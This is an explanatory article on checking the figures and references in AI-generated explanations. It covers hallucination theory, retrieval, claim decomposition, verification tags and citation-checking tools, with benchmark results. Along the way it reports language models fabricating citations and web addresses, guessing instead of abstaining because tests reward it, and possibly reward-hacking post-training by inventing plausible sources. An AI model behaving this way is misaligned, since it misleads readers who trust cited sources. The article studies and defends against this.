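# Verifying numbers and citations in AI-generated explanations by retrieval, and the limits of automated fact-checking

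## What it means to verify a claim in an AI explanation

Automated claim verification uses software to check the statements in a text. In AI-generated text, these are mostly figures, references and facts that a reader would otherwise have to look up by hand. The software searches the web, a catalogue of publications or a statistical database, compares what it finds with the text, and marks each statement with the result. A typical mark is "verified", a word people use for several quite different findings.

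### Why language models write false statements

A language model is a program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). During pretraining, the model learns patterns in the writing. Some facts, such as most spellings, follow a pattern, but for a fact that doesn't, such as a stranger's birthday, the model has only whatever mentions appeared in the training text.

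In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a believable title and a year, but every title and year was wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

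The same paper derives a lower bound on such errors. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some false, and consider the seemingly easier job of sorting one kind from the other. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

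where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays the fraction is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. That leaves the sorting error, and no method can sort right birthdays from wrong ones for people whom the training text never mentions. A related result covers facts that the text mentions only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. All this assumes training text without errors, and real text has plenty.

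A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so post-training could in principle remove much of the guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess never lowers the score.

Some recent models decline to answer when they don't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4% in early December 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, so a model that declines when it lacks the answer has a low rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, which leaves about a fifth of the questions without a correct answer.

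References add another difficulty. Their format (surnames, a year, a title, a journal) is so regular that a model can easily reproduce it, but the particular combination that identifies a real article is arbitrary and can't be worked out from the format. Asking for references also seems to lead some models to invent them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of freely downloadable models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in post-trained versions but not in versions that had only been pretrained; the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Overall, the fabrication rate went from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. These rates should be discounted somewhat, because a third of the questions had no correct citation to give and the models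 were smaller than the leading ones.

Naboulsi suspects that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, and that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a judge who does not check it. Consistent with this, a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, apparently because it contained more citations. Naboulsi does not consider the case proven, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something.

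### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

The standard remedy is to let the model look things up before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system's retriever compared the user's question with 21 million Wikipedia passages and picked the five or ten closest, and a generator wrote the answer from the question and those passages. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each pair containing one from this system and one from a similar model without retrieval. They judged the retrieval system's question more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and less factual in 7.1%.

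Retrieval helps most where the facts the model learned in training are sparse or out of date. The operator can replace the index without retraining the model, and a reader can read the retrieved passages directly. Web search in current chatbots works on the same principle.

Retrieval does not guarantee that an answer matches the retrieved passages. A passage may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, or two passages may conflict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval-augmented systems, lists these problems among the reasons legal research tools with retrieval had hallucination rates of up to 33%. Models can also invent links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested models from 2025 that could search the web and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the models cited had probably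 never existed. The researchers guess that a model blends the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a new one, but they could not see inside the commercial systems to confirm this.

More errors appear when text passes through several programs. A "deep research" system divides the work among programs that search, take notes and write the final report, each driven by a language model. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three such systems by comparing what each program wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searching program's excerpts from single documents were faulty in 3.8% of the sampled cases, while its summaries of all the documents found for a query were faulty in 62.0%. Some of the faulty sentences had no basis in the input. Others matched the input but had lost a citation, or relied on notes that never had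 one. An automated judge assigned these labels and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Four questions behind the word "verified"

Consider an invented example, a sentence that a language model might write when someone asks how the Philippine economy did in 2024:

> The Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2024 [1], mainly because lower interest rates raised household spending [2].

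Suppose an AI explanation contains a number, two citations and a causal claim. Citation [1] refers to the World Bank's database of development indicators. Citation [2] refers to a journal article with a plausible title and authors, but nobody ever wrote it. A reference to a work that does not exist is a fabricated citation, whether a model or a person made it up.

Someone who reports having "verified" this sentence might have answered any of these questions:

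1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Are its details (authors, title, year, identifier) right?
3. Does the work support the claim?
4. Is the claim true?

A reference can be wrong even when the work it cites exists. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a checker for such errors because models get a year or an author's name wrong in an otherwise correct reference, or attach a working link to a title that belongs to no paper. A reader who clicks such a link finds a real article and may not check further. Khajavi and colleagues state that their tool checks whether the cited work exists and whether the reference's details are correct, but not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it.

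That next step requires reading the source. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) classifies fabricated references by severity, and the most severe level is an accurate reference to a real paper that does not support the claim. If [2] were a real article on Philippine interest rates that never mentioned household spending, every catalogue lookup would succeed, but the citation would still not support the claim. Ali and Elawady recommend checking for this selectively, since it takes judgement and labour.

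In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a workable definition of support. A source passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s". For example, "According to the World Bank's database, the Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2024" passes this test. The test also allows modest inference. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although it never states his age.

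Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the claim is true, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. A claim can therefore be fully supported by its source and still be false. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give such answers when the source contains an error. The researchers took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly without any documents, then gave it a passage in which they had edited one statement to favour a wrong answer. When they instructed seven commercial models to treat the documents as the primary source even if the documents seemed mistaken, the models switched to the wrong answer on 20% to 25% of the questions on average, depending on where in the passage the false statement appeared. When the instructions allowed the models to fall back on prior knowledge, the figure was 8% to 13%. Because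 the researchers planted the errors, these rates do not indicate how often sources are wrong.

A source can also support a false claim because it is out of date. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were reliable on many of the questions, but the chatbots sometimes gave a superseded figure or policy as the current one. An old page may still support such an answer.

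A claim can also be true when its citation does not support it. Lower interest rates may have raised household spending in the Philippines and driven most of the growth, even though [2] does not exist. A fabricated citation is good evidence that the writer had no source in hand, but it does not settle whether the claim is true.

Researchers have mostly studied the links from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source one or two at a time. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, no current benchmark covers the whole chain.

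### From explanation to tags

A verification system first splits the explanation into claims, which are statements that someone can check separately. For each claim, it searches a retrieval backend (a search index, bibliographic catalogue or database) for evidence. A checker, which may be a set of fixed rules or another language model, compares the claim with the results and gives a verdict, which the system displays as a tag beside the claim. From the Philippine sentence, the system would extract at least the growth figure and the causal statement, and it would look up the two references separately. It looks up the growth figure in the World Bank's database, where the stored value is 5.69201612823412, which rounds to 5.7 (Solatorio, 2025, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*). It searches a catalogue of publications for the title in [2] and finds no match.

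A reader can then meet four tags:

- Verified: the checker found evidence that it judged to support the claim.
- Contradicted: the checker found evidence that it judged to conflict with the claim.
- Unverifiable: the checker looked and could not find enough evidence to decide.
- Unchecked: nobody looked the claim up, so it carries no verdict.

The first three correspond to the labels of FEVER, a widely used fact-checking benchmark on which Lewis and colleagues tested their system: Wikipedia supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. Working systems need the fourth because they leave some claims unchecked. In Solatorio's scheme for official statistics, a number that the model has not linked to a database entry stays "bare" and appears unmarked, while a number that fails its check gets a warning. If both looked the same, readers could not tell whether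 a number had failed its check or had never been checked.

"Verified" in this sense means that a checker has judged the claim to be supported by a source, and the checker may be mistaken. Solatorio says that a mark in his own system guarantees only that the number matches a chosen source, which may itself be wrong.

"Unverifiable" is also easy to misread as "false". *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), for example, labels a citation existing, fabricated or unresolved according to how closely it matches a catalogue record. On a sample of 100 citations, human labellers agreed with 97% of the "existing" labels but only 43% of the "unresolved" ones. The unresolved group included both real papers with incomplete records and fabrications that resembled unrelated work. The causal half of the Philippine sentence would probably be labelled unverifiable if the checker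 looked only for [2]. A search can come up empty because the citation is fabricated or because the article is genuine but obscure.

Verification matters for the oversight of AI because people increasingly receive explanations that they cannot judge directly. Someone who knows nothing about the Philippine economy cannot assess the whole sentence, and may take the two bracketed numbers as a sign of care. Solatorio notes that users often assume a cited figure is faithful to its source. With tags, the same reader learns that the growth figure matches an official database and that the checker found no support for the explanation of that growth. The hope is that a person can judge an explanation by its checked parts, but in this sentence the checker could not confirm the only part that gives a reason for the growth.

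## Splitting an explanation into claims and searching for evidence

Researchers use the term "decompose-then-verify" for splitting a text into claims and checking each one. If the splitter distorts a claim, the checker assesses a claim that isn't in the explanation.

### From sentences to claims

Suppose the invented explanation of Philippine growth has a second sentence:

> The Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2024 [1], mainly because lower interest rates raised household spending [2]. Its inflation rate also fell that year, which is welcome news, and the central bank should keep cutting rates.

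*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that splits such a text into claims, sentence by sentence. A language model first removes anything unverifiable. In the second sentence, "welcome news" is an opinion and "should keep cutting rates" is advice, so only the fall in inflation remains.

The model then uses the question and the neighbouring sentences to resolve ambiguity. "Its" becomes "the Philippines'" and "that year" becomes "2024". Grammar can also be ambiguous. For example, a sentence about advances in solar power and farming at two companies may mean that each company made advances in both fields, or that each made advances in only one. If the context does not make the meaning clear, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, so even its clear parts go unchecked.

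Finally, the model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred words in square brackets, so that a reader can see what it added. The result might be:

1. The Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2024.
2. Lower interest rates raised household spending [in the Philippines in 2024].
3. Higher household spending was the main reason the Philippine economy grew in 2024.
4. The inflation rate [in the Philippines] fell in [2024].

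The system also has to record that the first claim cites [1] and the next two rely on [2], so it can check the references later.

A single passage could state claim 1 or 4 outright, but claims 2 and 3 probably require reasoning across several. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking summaries against their source documents, sends directly stated claims to two small models that compare texts. For claims that need inference, a language model lists its premises and reasons from them in numbered steps. A person can inspect the claims, evidence and steps, which form a tree under the summary. In one example, the language model confirms that SriLankan Airlines closed its air-taxi service but finds no evidence that the rest of its fleet is all Airbus.

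*HalluTree* had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts) of 74.6%, averaged over five test sets. This fell to 67.2% when the researchers treated every claim as directly stated and to 72.6% when they treated every claim as an inference, so sorting claims into these two types helps. However, a specialised checker that builds no tree scored 76.1%.

### FActScore and SAFE

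Two older systems set the pattern for this work, and newer papers still use them as baselines. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to grade long answers that mix true and false statements. They split each answer into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculated

score = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts

averaged over the answers that a model gave. Their source was Wikipedia and their test was to write biographies of 183 people. Human annotators gave the ChatGPT of that time a score of 58.3%. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model.

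Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which they describe as having an error rate below 2%. That figure is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole model, using the best variant for each model, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. By the same measure, a checker that tossed a coin for every fact would be only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT. The variant that was best at judging single facts did not always give the most accurate overall score, and most of its mistakes were false acceptances. Accuracy on single facts is what matters for tags, because each tag applies to a single claim.

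In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It searched Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrote each fact to stand alone and discarded facts irrelevant to the question. The Decoder reports that SAFE gave the same rating as human annotators on 72% of 16,011 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 and the humans in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the humans.

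The DeepMind paper called this "superhuman" performance. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports an objection from Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. No professional fact-checkers took part. The human ratings came from an earlier dataset, apparently FActScore's, since the cost per answer is the same. If so, the comparison was also uneven because the annotators could consult only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web.

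Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three annotators, free to use the whole internet, labelled 786 facts from biographies. FActScore's automatic version agreed with the majority on 70% of the facts, SAFE on 84%, and the researchers' own system, BAFE, on 89%. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and makes one Google search only if the page does not support the fact. SAFE is a decent checker, but it still gave the wrong verdict on roughly one fact in six when compared with people who had equal access to evidence.

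### What splitting loses

Researchers have since looked more closely at the splitting step. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, then had a language model compare the resulting claims with the original sentences. VeriScore and DnD are two other research systems.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out or only implied |
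|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore excludes nearly all opinions but loses 44% of the checkable details. DnD keeps the most detail, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the text. Claimify's own developers produced these results using an OpenAI model that is now old, so the ranking matters less than the trade-off between keeping detail and excluding opinions and unsupported claims.

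A claim that is faithful to its source can still get the wrong verdict if it lacks context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might turn up evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI, and the checker would mark the claim false. To measure this problem, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible and searched for evidence on both. With Claimify and Google Search, the two versions got different verdicts in 11.5% of cases. In another 7.9%, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. The other splitters did slightly worse.

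Researchers also disagree about how finely to split an explanation. Splitting has no natural stopping point. As Metropolitansky and Larson point out, a claim that California banned plastic bags contains the claim that California exists. Software tends to split more finely than people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those. However, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers do not perform best on the smallest claims.

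One response is to train the splitter to suit the checker. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, rewarded a small model both for well-formed claims and for correct verdicts further down the line. It produced about 8 claims per text on average, where FActScore's method produced 23. The final verdicts also improved, from an F1 of 65.5% to 71.8%. (F1 is high only if a checker finds most cases of a kind and is seldom wrong when it reports one.)

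Another approach is to keep a fact's conditions attached to it. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use the example of a French population figure that holds for 2026 and excludes overseas departments. If a splitter puts the figure, the date and the exclusion in separate claims, the bare figure may fail its check because it lacks context. If the splitter keeps all three together, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* stores the figure as the core fact and labels each condition separately, so the checker can mark only the year as wrong.

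Splitting a claim may not be worthwhile when the right evidence is already at hand. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting gave no consistent gain in accuracy, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues found that a large Qwen model scored an F1 of 86.2% when it checked short claims whole and 85.9% when it split them with *TriQua*. A smaller Qwen model scored 87.6% and 83.5%, respectively. After splitting, one wrongly rejected piece is enough for the whole claim to be rejected. But these tests leave out the search, where smaller claims may make better queries. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved retrieval for partly correct numerical claims.

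Splitting text into very small claims particularly harms explanations, because it can remove the links between facts. Careless splitting could reduce the first Philippine sentence to "interest rates fell", "household spending rose" and "the economy grew 5.7%". All three claims could be true even if household spending was not the main cause of growth.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how often checkers miss such a change. They broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in a false order, which kept each event accurate but changed what seemed to cause what. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection 100, FActScore scored 50.45, because splitting the text into claims discarded the order of events, the only evidence of the deception. GPT-4o mini,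 which read the text whole, did best of the existing methods but scored only 64.2.

Several newer systems try to preserve the links between claims. Magomere and colleagues' splitter identifies causal and temporal relations before splitting the text, and *TRUST Agents* (2026) returns a list of causal links and a logical formula along with the claims. Zheng and colleagues' method checks both the events and their order, and it beat earlier splitting methods by more than 8%. However, the survey *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

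### Writing queries and ranking passages

A query such as "Philippines GDP growth 2024" is enough for claim 1. The query for claim 3 needs more care, because one that names household spending as the main reason may mostly return pages that support that claim. A query such as "causes of Philippine growth 2024" can also return pages that give other explanations.

In SAFE, a language model writes a query, reads the results and tries again, five times by default. More searching does not always help. Zhao and colleagues found that many of SAFE's results were duplicates and that extra results could distract the checker. In Metropolitansky and Larson's context test, Claimify's claims did equally well with five Google queries and with a single Bing query.

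The system must then pick out the useful passages. BM25, the older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Embedding models instead turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they can match "consumers bought more" with "household spending rose". *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks text against the web. On text by ChatGPT, the tool's F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.46 with BM25 and 0.84 with the best embedding models.

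Many systems combine the two. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, score each sentence *i* as

R<sub>i</sub> = αS<sub>i</sub> + (1 − α)B<sub>i</sub>

where S is its similarity in meaning to the claim, B is its BM25 score (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and α sets the balance. On 166 scientific claims, α = 0.9 worked best. A sentence with the right evidence came first for 56% of the claims and was among the top five for 94%. BM25 alone managed 49% and 93%, so the gain was small, perhaps because the system only had to search one abstract per claim. Even with the correct document in hand, it missed the evidence for about one claim in seventeen.

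### Retrieval errors and judgement errors

A checker may give a wrong verdict because of a fault in the search or in the comparison. Boonsanong and colleagues traced 30 wrong verdicts from their tool and attributed 53.3% to faulty retrieval, 26.7% to badly formed claims and 20.0% to faulty judgement. Retrieval failed when the search engine did not find a relevant page or a website blocked the program that tried to read it. The Decoder, however, reports that SAFE's failures came mainly from incorrect reasoning. Thirty cases is a small sample, and both systems relied on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Better models should reduce errors of judgement, but they will still lack evidence when the search fails to retrieve the relevant page.

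Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested splitting without search. They used 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. Annotators read news articles about each event and marked the sentences relevant to each part of a rumour. A Qwen model reached an F1 of 0.56 when it checked the rumours whole, and 0.63 when the researchers gave it the parts, the matching sentences and the correct verdict on each part.

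Correct verdicts on the parts mattered as much as matching each part to its evidence. Without verdicts, the model scored 0.55 even with matched evidence, slightly below its score on the unsplit rumour. With verdicts predicted by a model, some of them wrong, it scored 0.60, but this dropped to 0.43 when every part had the same full set of evidence. The annotators matched evidence to parts by hand, but a working system has to do this through search.

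### What each backend can hold

A closed corpus is a fixed collection of texts, such as a copy of Wikipedia. Its operator knows what is in it and can repeat a search exactly, but the corpus contains nothing added after the copy was made. A search can also miss evidence that is on an unexpected page. Zhao and colleagues mention a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked the director's name as unsupported because it checked only Flaherty's page, and the name was on the film's page.

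The open web covers far more, but search engines return short extracts that often lack context, and they mix official sources with blogs. Boonsanong and colleagues let users exclude types of source and see how the score changes. Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet. In Akhter and colleagues' data, 31% of the rumours were labelled "unverified", typically because articles from within two days of the event did not settle them.

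A bibliographic catalogue holds the details of each publication and sometimes an abstract. It does not contain the articles themselves, which hold the reasoning and most of the findings.

A knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, stores facts as triples: a subject, a relation and an object. This format suits birthplaces and populations better than more complicated statements. When Liu and colleagues used an existing tool to turn text into plain triples, about 99% of the triples from biographies followed from the text, but only 91% to 93% of those from answers on more abstract subjects did. Wikidata can attach a date or a condition to a fact, but it cannot attach a further condition to that condition. It also has no obvious way to store an argument that one cause of growth outweighed the others.

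A system checking the Philippine explanation would therefore need several backends. Besides the database and the catalogue, it would need a way to find an economic analysis for claims 2 and 3. Such an analysis may not exist, and if it does, it might be on the open web or in a subscription journal that the search cannot reach.

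## Checking that a cited work exists

A catalogue of publications can show whether a cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly. But many checkers flag genuine references as fabricated, and the large audits of published papers give different estimates of how common fabricated citations are.

### From reference to verdict

The checker first parses the reference, splitting it into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and identifier. The usual identifier is a DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for each article. CITECHECK, the tool by Khajavi and colleagues, parses with fixed rules and calls a language model only when the rules miss the main fields. Parsing is harder when the references are in a PDF, because the program has to rebuild each entry from the text on the page. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report in *HalluCitation Matters*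 that the parser GROBID sometimes found only about 10 references in a paper that had 50, because the list ran over several pages.

The next step is to look up the work. CITECHECK searches by title in Crossref, which holds the records that publishers register with their DOIs, and in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which are free indexes of more than 200 million works each. If none of the three returns a close match, it searches the web. It can also look up a paper by its number on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal publication.

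The checker then measures how well the reference matches the closest record. For titles, a common measure is

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses a different title measure, based on shared words, and combines it with three other fields:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

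Each field ranges from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.85 is labeled "existing", a score of at least 0.60 but below 0.85 is labeled "unresolved", and a score below 0.60 is labeled "fabricated".

In a weighted sum like this, a matching title can make up for wrong authors. Suppose a reference has the exact title, year and venue of a real paper but lists four people who did not write it. It scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. If one of the four surnames is right, the score rises to 0.85 and the reference counts as existing.

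Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, use a stricter rule:

verdict = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

Each term is 1 if the field matches the record and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch makes the reference "fake". The title must match strictly, but names may be written differently, and the venue and year may change when a preprint becomes a published article.

To save money, CiteAudit tries the cheapest check first:

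1. It compares the reference with a memory of references that it has already verified, and accepts it at once if the similarity in meaning exceeds 0.92.
2. Otherwise it searches the web, reads the top results and has a language model apply the all-fields rule.
3. If that fails, it retrieves records from Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI registers and applies the rule again. Only a reference that fails here gets the verdict "fake".

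The memory check does not compare the fields one by one, so a copy of a verified reference with one author changed might pass. "Fake" here also covers both a real paper with a wrong author and a paper that nobody wrote. CITECHECK separates these cases by having a language model score the match from 0 to 10, then sorting references into exact (7.25 or more), minor (a real work with some wrong details) and major (below 1.25, no matching work).

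### The forms that fabricated citations take

The best-studied fabricated citations come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 papers that the conference accepted in 2025 and published 100 citations that its staff had confirmed as fabricated. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault.

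| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: nothing matches a real work | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial corruption: real and false details mixed | 27 | The nine authors of a real 2020 paper, with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Identifier hijacking: a working identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 | A paper on "few-shot learning" with the arXiv number of an unrelated paper |
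| Placeholder: text that the model never filled in | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic: a plausible title with no work behind it | 1 | A title on language models credited to a researcher who writes on that subject |

The types overlap, so Ansari gave each citation a second label for its next most obvious fault. The second label was "semantic" for 63 citations and "identifier hijacking" for 29. Counting both labels, about a third of the citations had a hijacked identifier. One person did all the sorting, and the line between total fabrication and partial corruption is not sharp.

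Hijacked identifiers are the hardest to spot in a quick check because the link leads to a real paper, though not the one cited. A program that only tests whether a DOI resolves will miss them too. A sound checker retrieves the title and authors registered under the identifier and compares them with the reference. When CITECHECK finds a real paper behind the identifier but a very different title, it sends the case to a language model for another review.

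In the same 100 citations, author names were a better sign of fabrication than titles. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, ran the citations through AtomGPT, a free checker that compares references with Semantic Scholar. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". On a scale from 0 to 100, the titles' average similarity to the closest real title was 62. The average for authors was only 8, because most of the listed authors had not written the matching paper. AtomGPT nevertheless gives the title 60% of the weight and authors 25%.

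All six false acceptances had a title almost identical to a real one. In two of them, AtomGPT had failed to extract any authors, and its scoring formula replaces a missing author score with the title score. A reference with an unreadable author list is therefore judged almost entirely on its title, the field that is easiest to make plausible. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight, or refusing to verify any reference whose authors do not match. Their test included no genuine references, so they could not measure false alarms, and they point out that a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

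### How well the checkers perform

Khajavi and colleagues tested CITECHECK on 792 physics citations. Some were genuine, and the researchers had altered others with a language model. They compared CITECHECK with three general-purpose models that received the same definitions of exact, minor and major. The first three columns of figures are F1 scores, in per cent.

| System | Exact | Minor | Major | Accuracy |
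|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITECHECK | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 75.0 | 70.1 | 90.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 73.0 | 61.8 | 83.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.4 without search | 56.1 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without search | 55.6 | 45.8 | 63.9 | 55.6 |

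Web search helped every model, most of all Gemini. Wholly invented references were the easiest to classify. Minor errors were harder because a checker has to tell a wrong author from an acceptable abbreviation. The test conditions were fairly favorable, though, because the references were all in one tidy format and 85% of the original citations led to arXiv, where a paper is easy to find.

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on two sets of references. The generated set had 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that the researchers altered or invented. The real-world set had 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones they found in manuscripts and public records. The table shows the share of fakes each system caught and the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged.

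| System | Generated: fakes caught | Generated: false alarms | Real-world: fakes caught | Real-world: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.6% | 38.2% | 50.1% | 38.2% |
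| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.0% | 26.2% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |

GPT-5.2 did very well on the generated set, with no false alarms, but it flagged nearly half of the genuine references in the real-world set. GPTZero's false alarms also rose sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught almost every generated fake only because it flagged almost everything. Real reference lists have missing fields and odd formatting, which may explain part of the drop. Shi and colleagues also tried some models through their web interfaces and found that the models did not reliably search even when told to.

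CiteAudit did best on both sets, but its own developers ran the test. For each of four systems, the false-alarm rates on the two sets differ by no more than 0.04 percentage points, although chance alone should produce differences of about a point with samples of this size. The exact figures deserve caution until someone repeats the test. Faulty references made up 14% of the real-world set, far more than in most published papers, so a larger share of any system's flags would be false alarms in ordinary use.

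Specialised tools did less well in an independent comparison. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which were fabricated or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
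| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the faulty references. The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change with a larger sample. Badalova and Mayr blame the errors mainly on faulty extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on automated access to them.

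A third label, "unresolved", makes a checker's "existing" and "fabricated" labels more reliable because the checker doesn't have to guess about references it cannot settle. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* applied its scoring formula to 17,443 citations that Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models had written from memory. Depending on the model and the instructions, 36% to 61% of the citations were labeled "unresolved". In the hand-checked sample of 100, the "existing" label was right 97% of the time, "fabricated" 88% and "unresolved" 43%. Of the 35 unresolved citations in that sample, 16 were fabrications and 4 were genuine.

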